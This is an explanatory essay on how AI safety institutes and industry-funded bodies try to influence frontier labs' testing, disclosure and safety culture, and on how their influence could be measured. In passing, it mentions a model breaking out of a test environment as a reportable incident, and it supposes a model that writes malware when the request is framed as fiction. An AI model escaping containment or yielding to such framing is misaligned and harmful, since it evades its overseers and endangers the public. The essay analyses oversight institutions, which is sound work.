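# How state-backed and industry-funded institutions shape responsible AI development practice

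## Which institutions are these, and which lab practices do they try to change?

AI safety institutes are public bodies that test, study and advise on advanced artificial intelligence. AI companies also pay for their own forums, standards bodies and research funds. Both kinds of institution try to influence the labs (the handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models). Very few of these institutions can order a lab to do anything. They test models that labs choose to share, write guidance, fund research and bring lab staff together. Their founders hope this will make careful development normal inside the companies.

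### How governments came to set up institutes

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed governments to think about the risks of very capable general-purpose models. At that time, companies usually briefed officials on those risks, according to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), an essay for the think tank Carnegie India. Britain announced a taskforce on such models in April 2023. That November it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, where the companies present committed to independent testing of their latest models. The same process produced the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), which describes itself on its website as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union soon set up similar bodies.

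*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, contrasts countries that built a new institute with countries that gave the job to an existing body. Britain built what CFG calls a startup within government. The US put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. Singapore designated its Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre with a S$50 million setup grant from 2022. The EU used its AI Office, which, unlike the others, also enforces a law, the AI Act, and can demand information from model providers and penalise them.

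At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link these bodies in an international network. The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Members were to share testing resources, exchange findings and monitor AI incidents together. Australia, France, Germany and Italy had not yet announced an institute.

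Two of the institutes have since changed their names. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name fitted the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with "AI" replaced by President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence".

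### Why institutes and promises, and not licences

The obvious alternative was licensing, under which a company would need a permit to release (or even train) a model above some level of capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. But a licensing authority needs a test and a pass mark, and governments had neither. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site from the months after Seoul, points out that developers' own evaluations followed no common standard and that nobody could reliably predict the upper limits of a model's abilities. Some tests, especially those involving national security, require officials with access to sensitive information. Even at Seoul, governments and companies only agreed to work out what level of risk would count as severe, with a deadline of February 2025. Governments therefore seemed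 to need an institute that hired researchers and built tests before they could write sensible rules. CFG calls this a reactive strategy, in which a government gathers information first and keeps the ability to act quickly later. CFG also warns that a government following this strategy may act too late.

Speed and politics both favored a voluntary approach. An institute could start inside an existing department without a new regulatory law, and CFG counts 81 days from the founding of the British body to its first progress report. Ministers also worried about the industry. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in October 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate, and in the US the Biden administration obtained voluntary public commitments, which no law enforces, from the leading companies. Mohanty and Bharadwaj, arguing for an Indian institute, expected companies to support one partly because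 it could help head off burdensome regulation. However, the EU was passing binding law in the same period, and Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most advanced developers in its 2024 manifesto. The voluntary approach has nonetheless lasted. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asks the labs to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

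### The bodies that companies pay for

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. The founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, lists the Forum's tasks as identifying good safety practice, supporting research and passing information about risks between companies and governments. To join, a company must develop and deploy frontier models and show a "strong commitment" to their safety. The Forum later widened its definition of a frontier model to any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so that more companies could take part. The Forum is a non-profit trade association under US tax law but says it does no lobbying.

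The Partnership on AI is older and broader than the Forum. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft started it in 2016, and it brings companies together with charities, academics and news organisations. MLCommons is an engineering consortium best known for benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. It also produces safety benchmarks. The AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers with money from the Forum's four founders and some philanthropists.

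The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and its wealth consists largely of shares in the company. Two other bodies fall between state and industry. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which develops tools for testing AI systems, belongs to the government's media and communications authority, but its leading members include companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft. China's AI Safety and Development Association is a coalition of universities and state-linked research institutes that represents China much as AI safety institutes represent other countries.

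| Body | Set up | Who pays | Who governs | Latest budget or staff figure | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | November 2023 | UK government | Two directors, inside a government department | Over 100 technical staff; an extra £120m in the October 2026 budget package | Nothing |
| CAISSI (US) | Early 2024, as the US AI Safety Institute | US government | Commerce Department, through NIST; acting director only | $10m a year, plus a loan | Nothing |
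| AI Verify Foundation (Singapore) | June 2023 | Singapore government and member companies | Government authority, with leading members | — | Nothing |
| AI Safety and Development Association (China) | February 2025 | — | Member universities and institutes | — | No known powers |
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Member companies' fees | Board of member companies | — | Nothing beyond membership terms |
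| Partnership on AI | September 2016 | Companies and charitable foundations | Board of company and non-company directors | — | Nothing |
| MLCommons | December 2020 | Members' dues | Board drawn from members | — | Rules for those who submit benchmark results |
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | Four labs and philanthropists | Frontier Model Forum | Over $10m at launch | Conditions on its grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2015; present form October 2025 | Its shares in OpenAI | Its own board | $25bn pledge of giving, October 2025 | Appoints OpenAI's directors |

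A dash marks a missing figure.

Published comparisons of the American and British budgets differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer's newsletter article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and says Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the centre's regular funding has not changed in three fiscal years. A bill in Congress would double it to $20 million, though the bill's sponsor thinks the centre needs closer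 to $100 million.

Britain's institute has had a more secure start, with over £100 million in initial funding and a promise to keep its budget at the 2024/25 level until 2030. Its place in government is less certain. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the new government would disband AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and move its work into a larger business department.

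NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards among the centre's tasks, but lists no power to demand a model or stop its release. According to Transformer, nobody at the labs or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the centre. The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where federal officials crash-test cars, publish the data and then set binding national standards. AISI has no regulatory powers either, and influences government through advice. In November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

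### The practices at stake

Much of what these bodies publish is about "responsible" or "safe" development, which is too vague to check. Practices, meaning what a lab does as distinct from what its policies say, can be checked. Six matter most, and each leaves some trace that an outsider could look for.

- Testing before release, by someone outside the lab. The usual trace is the system card, the technical report that a lab publishes with a new model, which may name the testers and their findings. The kind of access matters a good deal. A tester with "black-box" access can only send the model prompts and read its answers, while "white-box" access also opens up its internal workings. It also makes a difference whether the tester gets the model before or after the lab has tuned its behaviour. *AI Safety Institutes* makes the point that the access companies volunteer may be too thin for a thorough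 evaluation.
- Publishing results. Here one can check whether the findings appear at all, whether they appear before or after the release, and whether the unflattering ones are there.
- Securing model weights. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Outsiders see very little of this practice. They have to rely on audits, on the lab's own account of its security, or on news of a theft.
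- Reporting incidents, such as a model that breaks out of a test environment. The useful facts are how long the lab took to report, whom it told, and whether somebody else disclosed the event first. NIST has published guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.
- Following a safety framework. This is a lab's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities trigger which protections. An observer can compare the written trigger with what the lab did once a model reached it, provided that the wording is precise and the lab discloses the test results.
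- Delaying a release. A delay is visible only if the lab had announced a date or explains itself afterwards. The cause also needs checking. In 2026 the US government used export controls to block two Anthropic models and held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and Transformer reports that the American testing centre had only a peripheral part in those decisions.

Some of these practices are becoming legal requirements. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The state has also started its own testing programme at Binghamton University, though its researchers can study only what companies make public. Once a law requires a practice, a lab's compliance is only weak evidence of a voluntary body's influence.

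A culture of responsibility, by contrast, is the habits and expectations that decide what staff do when no rule applies. Suppose an engineer notices an odd result the evening before a launch, in a test that no policy requires. Culture determines whether she mentions it, whether her manager is glad she did, and whether people think it normal to delay the launch by a day. A lab can complete every test in its framework while its staff regard the tests as paperwork, and a lab with hardly any written policy can have careful staff. Outsiders cannot judge culture from a system card, so the evidence has to come from staff surveys, former employees' accounts, and how a lab behaves in an emergency nobody planned for.

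## Why should an outside body change how a lab behaves, and why might it fail to?

Careful development takes money and time that a lab's rivals may not spend. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, argue that this competition can push companies into taking more risk than they would like. They argue that outside pressure and agreements between labs can correct this.

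### Why competition makes care expensive

Responsible development requires spending on testing, better data and research into a system's likely effects. Less obviously, it can reduce sales. A self-driving car with a speed limit is safer but less attractive to buyers, and a company that refuses to build certain kinds of facial recognition loses those sales. Delay may cost the most, because the first company to market often gains customers who find it hard to switch and has first call on scarce staff and hardware.

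If one lab cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals expect to fall behind, so they have a reason to cut theirs too. Once they all have, the labs rank roughly as they did before, but their systems are riskier. This "race to the bottom" is a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each party has a reason not to.

Drug companies also gain from being early, but competition does not usually drive them to keep lowering their safety standards. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers already penalize drug companies for their failures. These pressures are weaker on AI companies because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and regulators struggle to measure the risk. An outside body could supply some of the missing pressure.

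This argument assumes that being first is a large advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since late entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes. To examine a bad case, they also treat companies as seeking only profit, though they think this is false. A lab whose staff care about safety for its own sake should need less outside pressure.

### A game with two labs

Suppose labs A and B each choose between careful and careless development. The numbers below are illustrative and stand for whatever the labs value, mostly profit.

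| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 7 |
| **A is careless** | A gets 7, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 7 by being careless and 6 by being careful. If B is careless, A gets 3 by being careless and 2 by being careful. A does better by 1 being careless in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both labs end up careless and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

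Trust does not help here. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will be careful. Then A expects the following:

- from care, 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p*
- from carelessness, 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 4*p*

The gap is 1 whatever the value of *p*.

An outside body can close the gap by lowering the cost of being careful. It might supply tests that the lab would otherwise have to build, or pay for the safety research. If this help is worth more than 1 to a careful lab, care becomes the better choice. Help worth 0.5 saves the lab some money but doesn't change its decision.

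A body can also deter carelessness by raising the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. The expected penalty must exceed 1, so a penalty of 4 works only if the body catches more than one careless lab in four. If it catches one in five, the expected penalty is only 0.8, and carelessness is still better for the lab by 0.2. If it catches one in three, care is better by about 0.3. A penalty smaller than 1 fails even when detection is certain. The two methods add up, so a body that takes 0.5 off the cost of care and can bring about a penalty of 4 needs to catch only slightly more than one careless lab in eight.

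Hardly any of the existing bodies can fine a lab, but a lab can also be penalized through lost customers, a lost government contract or bad publicity. Askell and colleagues also suggest rewards, such as early access to the newest computing hardware for companies that behave well. Most of these penalties and rewards depend on someone else acting on the body's findings.

A body that only publishes principles leaves all four payoffs unchanged, so the labs remain careless. If the principles are so well received that A raises its estimate of the probability that B will be careful from 0.2 to 0.9, A's expected payoff from care rises from 2.8 to 5.6, but its expected payoff from carelessness rises from 3.8 to 6.6. Carelessness is still better for A by 1, so A has no more reason to be careful than before.

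Askell and colleagues use letters in place of numbers, and derive five factors that make cooperation likelier:

- High trust: each lab expects the others to be careful (a high *p*).
- Shared upside: mutual care pays well (the 6).
- Low exposure: a careful lab loses little when its rival is careless (the 2).
- Low advantage: a careless lab gains little from a careful rival (the 7).
- Shared downside: mutual carelessness is bad for everyone (the 3).

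They recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals, doing safety research jointly, opening development to oversight, and adding incentives for high standards. They argue that oversight raises trust and lowers both exposure and advantage.

Bodies with weaker powers can have more influence when carelessness is less rewarding. Suppose customers dislike reckless companies enough that a careless lab facing a careful one gets 5 instead of 7. If *p* is the probability A gives to the other lab being careful, A now expects 3 + 2*p* from carelessness and still expects 2 + 4*p* from care, so it does better by being careful whenever *p* is above one half. A forum where labs show each other their safety work could then change what they do by building trust, without any power to punish. Much of the disagreement about voluntary bodies is about whether real labs face these payoffs or the harsher ones,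 which is an empirical question.

Repetition also helps, because labs release new models again and again. Suppose each lab stays careful until it sees the other being careless, and is careless from then on. A lab that cheats gains 1 once and loses 3 in every later round, so cheating leaves it worse off overall if it gives the next round more than a quarter of the weight it gives the present one. This only works if each lab can see what the other did. A body that tests models and publishes the results can make that possible, even if it never penalises anyone. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, which weakens the effect.

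The model also leaves out that care comes in degrees, that a lab may be careless without meaning to be, and that two labs may honestly disagree about whether one broke an agreement. Outside testers could help with the last two problems.

### Expertise, pooled knowledge and speed

A public institute with its own researchers gives officials a source of advice other than the companies, and so a better chance of regulating neither too strictly nor too loosely. According to a report by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, summarised in *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024), government status helps the British, American and Japanese institutes get access to leading models and gives them leverage over reluctant companies. Since the institutes have little authority of their own, that leverage presumably comes from what the government might do later.

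Labs also know things that would be useful to one another, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways they can collaborate. When labs test each other's models, they find problems that the developer's staff overlooked. When they report accidents and near misses to each other, one lab need not repeat another's mistake. Shared computing power lets smaller labs do more safety testing. These measures make it easier for labs to be careful, though a shared set of tests does less to reduce what a lab loses by releasing later.

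If rival labs agreed to pause together, neither would fall behind the other by waiting. Felstead includes such pauses in his list, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may attract antitrust scrutiny. He argues that fear of this may deter cooperation even where the law would allow it, and notes that Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on what companies may do together. An industry-funded body may therefore need the government's help to attempt the cooperation that would matter most.

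Institutes can also act faster than legislation. Askell and colleagues doubt that slow, reactive regulation can keep up with AI, and point out that companies can move to another country. Iyer describes the institutes as fairly free of bureaucracy, and suggests this may be because they have so little regulatory authority. If so, giving an institute real powers would probably slow it down.

### How organisations come to resemble one another

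A lab can also change because its idea of normal behaviour changes. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) described three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, especially the state. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share ideas of good practice and take them from one employer to the next.

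Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, uses WNET as an example, a public television station in New York that Powell and DiMaggio studied during the Reagan years. The government had cut its funding, and the station could not risk upsetting its critics in Washington. It hired consultants, who recommended replacing its many small, independent departments with a more top-down structure. WNET came to resemble other broadcasters.

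AI labs face similar pressures. A lab may want government contracts, or may not know what a decent safety framework looks like and borrow a rival's. Its safety staff may have worked at other labs and expect certain tests before a launch. An institute can add to each pressure by publishing guidance that is easy to copy, or by training people who later join the labs. This influence doesn't depend on penalties, so it is the best argument for bodies that look useless in the game above.

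But organisations can copy bad practices as easily as good ones. The WNET consultants wanted to make the station "seem modern", which is a different aim from making better programmes. It is also hard to tell who started a trend. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* reviews later research in this tradition and treats similarity as a possible result of ideas spreading. If five labs publish similar safety frameworks, an idea has probably spread, but the similarity does not show that it came from an institute.

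### Capture

The classic case against overseers is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. In the early 1930s, American railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long (so trucks competed less) and where roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

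Stigler's explanation of regulatory capture, as ProMarket (2021) summarises it, is that a small group of producers can organise more easily than a large number of consumers, and can lobby, fund campaigns and offer jobs to former politicians. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, resources are concentrated in a few firms, and those firms know far more than officials do. Policymakers who realise they lack knowledge ask for expert help, and the dominant companies supply the experts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this can happen without corruption.

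A state-backed institute without regulatory powers can't favour a lab through licences or price controls, but it can offer reassurance. A lab would benefit from a narrow official test followed by a polite report. The institute also depends on the lab's goodwill for access to the next model, and Iyer reports that critics fear capture for this reason. Politicians can also use an institute for their own purposes.

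Stigler's critics think he overstated his case, and an essay in ProMarket lists this first among the article's five weaknesses. Stigler himself listed limits on what an industry can get. For example, outsiders get a say, and American television channels went to small communities even though this did not maximise the industry's revenue. For AI, the better reply to the worry about capture is that a public institute is partly a remedy for it. If officials are vulnerable because only companies have the experts, a government that employs its own testers is less vulnerable. On this view, the risk of capture is a reason to give an institute secure funding and guaranteed access to models, but a weak reason to close it, since officials would then have to rely on the companies again.

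Capture is mainly a concern for state-backed institutes and for bodies with board members from outside the companies, such as the Partnership on AI. The concept explains little about the Frontier Model Forum, because its member companies already govern it.

### Adoption for show

Decoupling is a problem for state and industry bodies alike. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many departments and policies because society expects them to, whether or not these help with the work. Doing so brings trust and money and avoids the risk of looking negligent. But these features often get in the way of efficient work, so organisations tend to decouple their official structure, which satisfies outsiders, from their daily work, which carries on as before. Managers avoid close inspection, which would reveal the gap, and rely on "confidence and good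 faith".

In one of their examples, organisations need formal safety rules and safety departments once safety becomes a public issue, and "No Smoking" signs help to avoid a charge of negligence "regardless of their enforcement". They also mention economic forecasts that reassure investors even if nobody in the company reads or believes them.

Meyer and Rowan expected efficiency to matter most where outsiders can easily judge an organisation's output, and appearances to matter most where they cannot, as with schools. An AI lab seems to fit both descriptions. Customers and rivals can quickly see whether a new model is more capable, but hardly anyone outside the lab can see whether it is safe. One would expect labs to run their capability work efficiently and to be tempted to treat safety work as a matter of presentation. An outside body that asks only for documents, such as a published framework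 or a signed statement of principles, increases this temptation.

The best reason to prefer testing to pledges is that a body that inspects the work itself is harder to satisfy with paperwork. Even a policy that a lab adopts for show can have real effects later. A lab that sets up a safety team to impress outsiders still has to hire people for it, and some of them will take the job seriously. They can hold managers to the published policy, and managers who ignore it risk embarrassment. Meyer and Rowan observe that an organisation strengthens its internal dissidents when it lacks the features society expects.

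### Heading off the law

Industries sometimes regulate themselves to avoid government regulation, as Askell and colleagues mention in a footnote. AI companies may likewise pay for forums and sign promises so that legislators feel less need to act.

In the two-lab game, the labs have no reason to resist a law. Each gets 3 without a rule and would get 6 under an effective one, so they ought to ask for it. Real companies might resist a law because they expect it to be clumsy, or because one of them expects to win the race outright. The most troubling possibility is that much of the damage from carelessness falls on the public and isn't counted in the labs' payoffs. The labs would then find a voluntary body worth funding if it reassured legislators, even if it changed nothing inside the labs.

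This objection applies most obviously to industry-funded bodies, but also to state-backed institutes, because a minister under pressure to legislate can point to the institute as proof that the government is acting.

To support this charge, a critic has to show that a better law would otherwise have passed. The EU adopted its AI Act while the labs were setting up their forum. Voluntary work can also help lawmakers by producing the tests and definitions they need. The safety frameworks that New York's RAISE Act will require began as voluntary documents.

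Binding law is not certain to be better either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues against a central government regulator and warns that many groups besides AI companies have an interest in controlling one. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, media companies and the healthcare industry, among others, and they could press a regulator to protect them. That risk does not excuse an industry body that helps to block a reasonable bill. The Frontier Model Forum says it does no lobbying, though its member companies are free to lobby themselves.

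### Protecting the largest firms

Stigler also proposed that any industry with enough political power will use the state to keep newcomers out. He noted that the American aviation regulator had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Safety rules made in good faith can have a similar effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective much more easily than small ones. The 2010 US banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the business.

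Standards are most likely to shut out competitors when established labs write them, since those labs may choose tests that they can afford and their rivals cannot. A state-backed institute that tests only labs that volunteer does not keep anyone out of the market, unless the government makes its tests a condition of selling a model or winning a contract.

A law can apply only to large developers, as New York's does. Pooling tests and computing power can reduce what a small lab spends on taking care. Politics sometimes favours small firms too. When the US allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest got 3.8 per cent, by Stigler's own figures.

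Entrenchment may even make the race less dangerous. Askell and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be worst when the leading labs are close together, so labs with fewer close rivals might be more careful. But a lab that no longer feared competition would also have less reason to please customers who care about safety. People who mainly fear a catastrophe will weigh these effects differently from people who mainly fear concentrated power.

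### Rules that companies set for themselves

Even if a voluntary scheme worked, one could object that the labs had no right to decide the matter. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test of legitimacy from political theory, under which rule-makers must justify a rule with reasons that the people subject to it could reasonably accept. A second test is whether the people affected can challenge and overturn a decision. When a lab decides how much risk of a cyber-attack or an engineered disease is acceptable, most of the people who bear that risk are not its customers and have no vote on its board.

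Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI, including Britain's AISI, the EU's AI Act and the labs' voluntary commitments. He calls the voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six, but also the mechanism that governs the most capable AI systems. He acknowledges that his ratings are one analyst's judgments, and six cases cannot establish causes. The basic objection doesn't depend on his ratings, though, because it follows from who makes the decision.

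A defender of the labs can say that a promise binds only the company that makes it, that nobody needs the public's permission to be more careful than the law requires, and that a self-set rule is better than none while legislators are still deciding. This is a good defence of a lab that promises extra tests, but it is weaker when governments and the public start to treat the lab's own threshold as the official definition of "safe enough", because the lab has then decided for everyone.

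The objection is most serious for industry-funded bodies. A state-backed institute has a better claim to set standards that affect the public, because it answers to ministers and, through them, to voters. But it still has to explain its reasons to the public. If it tests a model and advises a minister in private, the people who bear the risk can't see those reasons, so they can't accept or reject them.

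## How could anyone tell that an institution changed a lab's practice?

Claims of influence are hard to check. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, sends the companies a questionnaire. In July 2026 its president, Max Tegmark, said this was "already having an impact in internal discussions", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). He may be right, but people can discuss a questionnaire without changing how they build or release a model, and Tegmark is not a neutral judge of his own project.

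An institution's influence on a lab has to pass through a chain of four links:

1. Contact: the lab deals with the body, for example by handing over a model for testing.
2. Policy: the lab changes a written rule in the direction the body wanted.
3. Conduct: the lab's staff do something differently.
4. Endurance: they keep doing it when it becomes costly, such as when a rival is about to launch.

Evidence that an institution changed a lab's policy doesn't show that it changed the lab's conduct, because the lab may have adopted the policy for show, a practice known as decoupling. Conduct can also change without a change in policy, as when engineers fix a flaw that a tester found.

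A body deserves credit for changing practice only if the evidence reaches the third link and comes at least partly from outside the lab and the body. Credit for a lasting change requires evidence that reaches the fourth link. In both cases, the evidence must also make other explanations less likely. There are too few labs to be certain, but a useful check is whether the evidence would look any different if the body had had no effect. A signed agreement usually fails this check, because a lab might sign one whether or not it meant to change anything.

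### What evidence bears on each link

| Evidence | Link | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements, and testers named in system cards | Contact | The lab may share a model too late for any finding to affect it |
| Dated versions of a safety framework | Policy | New wording may describe what staff already did |
| Finding-and-fix logs | Conduct | The lab may have known about the flaw already, or may leave unfixed ones out |
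| Incident reports | Conduct | A rise may mean more accidents or more honest reporting |
| Staff surveys | Conduct | Staff may be afraid to answer truthfully, or may not bother to think |
| Release decisions | Conduct and endurance | A lab may credit safety for a delay that had another cause |
| Former employees' testimony | Conduct and endurance | People who leave may not be typical of those who stay |

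A finding-and-fix log records when an outside tester reported a problem, what the lab changed, and when somebody tested the model again. It is the most useful item here because its dates can disprove a claim that the report caused the fix, if the fix came first.

Former employees can describe things that outsiders don't see. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that it had become difficult to ensure that principles guided actions, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned that autumn. In a resignation essay quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson wrote that, to his knowledge, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it continues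 to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). But Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". His agreement adds weight because he had more reason to defend the company than to criticise it.

People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of staff, but silence from the others doesn't necessarily mean they are content. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had made employees sign strict non-disparagement agreements. The researcher Jacob Coxon accused the labs of "gambling with our lives" when he quit Anthropic in September 2026, and a former colleague wrote that he had taken "the group chat public" (The Irish Times, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

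Testimony like this is better evidence of how a lab works than of why it changed. An employee who sat in a meeting about a launch may know that the lab changed the date because of a tester's report, but one who just saw that habits had improved can only guess why.

Outsiders sometimes count safety staff instead. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The first three labs called the estimate too low but gave no figures of their own. Even an exact count would measure only effort, so it could miss an institute's influence on how these people work if their number stayed the same.

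### What would have happened anyway

Suppose some labs join a voluntary testing scheme and others do not. The table gives the share of each group's releases for which the labs published test results. The figures are invented.

| | Before the scheme | After the scheme | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs in the scheme | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Labs outside it | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

Members of the scheme gained 30 points, but labs that never joined also gained 20, perhaps because customers had started asking for test results. If members would have gained the same 20 without the scheme, it accounts for 10 of their 30 points.

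Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It estimates what a lab would have done had the institution not existed. The estimate is only as good as the assumption that both groups would have gained equally without the institution.

A new law could make that assumption false. Suppose it covers only large developers and adds 20 points to the publication rate wherever it applies. All the members are large, but large developers make only half of the outsiders' releases. The law then adds 20 points to the members' rate and 10 to the outsiders' rate. If a general trend adds another 10 to both, the members gain 30 and the outsiders gain 20, as in the table, even though the scheme had no effect.

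The other problem is selection. Careful labs tend to join first because they already do most of what a scheme requires. Suppose that in the period before the table begins, future members went from 35% to 50% and the others from 35% to 40%. Future members were already gaining 10 points more than the others, so we would expect the same difference in gains in the next period even without a scheme. Checking earlier periods can reveal this, but not if a lab joined because its managers had just decided to take testing seriously, since its earlier figures would look ordinary.

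The 10 points could also be too low. If the outsiders published more partly because they were copying the members, the scheme caused some of their gain too. If they would have reached only 50% without that example, the general trend would account for 10 points, and the scheme would have added 20 points to the members' rate and 10 to the outsiders'.

Small numbers of releases also make differences hard to interpret. If the members made ten releases after the scheme began, a difference of 10 percentage points is one release, so one lab's decision, made for reasons outsiders don't know, could produce the whole effect.

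### Designs that could work with a handful of labs

When there are too few labs for statistics, a researcher can trace one decision in detail. For example, an institute might tell a lab on 3 March that its new model will write malware if a user phrases the request as fiction, and the lab might release the model with a fix on 20 March. If an engineer had already opened a ticket for the same flaw in February, the institute probably made little difference. If the launch plan of 1 March listed no further changes, and a memo of 5 March attributed the delay to the institute's report, the case for influence is strong.

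This method needs internal documents or interviews with people who were involved. It also needs a fair choice of cases. Labs and institutes will both readily describe their best examples, so the researcher should follow every finding from a given period, including those the lab ignored.

Researchers can also compare periods when testers had access to a lab's models with periods when they did not, such as the interruption of British access in 2026. But access rarely stops at random, and a political quarrel that shuts testers out may change the lab's behaviour in other ways. Models improve so quickly that versions a few months apart are quite different. The models' flaws must also be measured in the same way throughout, which is difficult if the testers who lost access were the ones measuring them.

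Random assignment deals best with selection, because chance decides who gets the treatment, not the lab's attitude. There are too few labs to randomise, but labs release many models and updates. An institute might test ten of a lab's next twenty updates, chosen at random, and then compare how many in each group still had serious flaws a month after release. It could also assign auditors to labs at random, as economists did with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

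Even this experiment would detect only large effects. Suppose nine of the ten tested updates were free of serious flaws, against five of the ten untested ones. If testing had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. Lessons from a tested update might also spread to the untested ones, which would hide some of the benefit. Nobody should leave a dangerous model untested for the sake of an experiment, so the lottery would have to be limited to minor updates or used to set how thorough the testing is.

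Finally, researchers can register predictions before an institute publishes guidance, stating which labs should change which practice, and by when, if the guidance matters. This would make it harder to credit the institute with whatever happened next. A lab could similarly deposit its release plan, including the launch date and planned safeguards, with a third party before outside testing starts. The difference between that plan and the actual release would be a rough measure of what the testers changed. A lab could make the testers look more influential by depositing a careless plan and then improving on it, so the plan should be the one its engineers are actually working from.

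### How other industries measure safety culture

None of these designs measures a lab's culture. Other dangerous industries measure theirs mostly by asking workers. The nuclear industry got the term "safety culture" from the International Atomic Energy Agency's assessment of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and has studied safety culture closely ever since.

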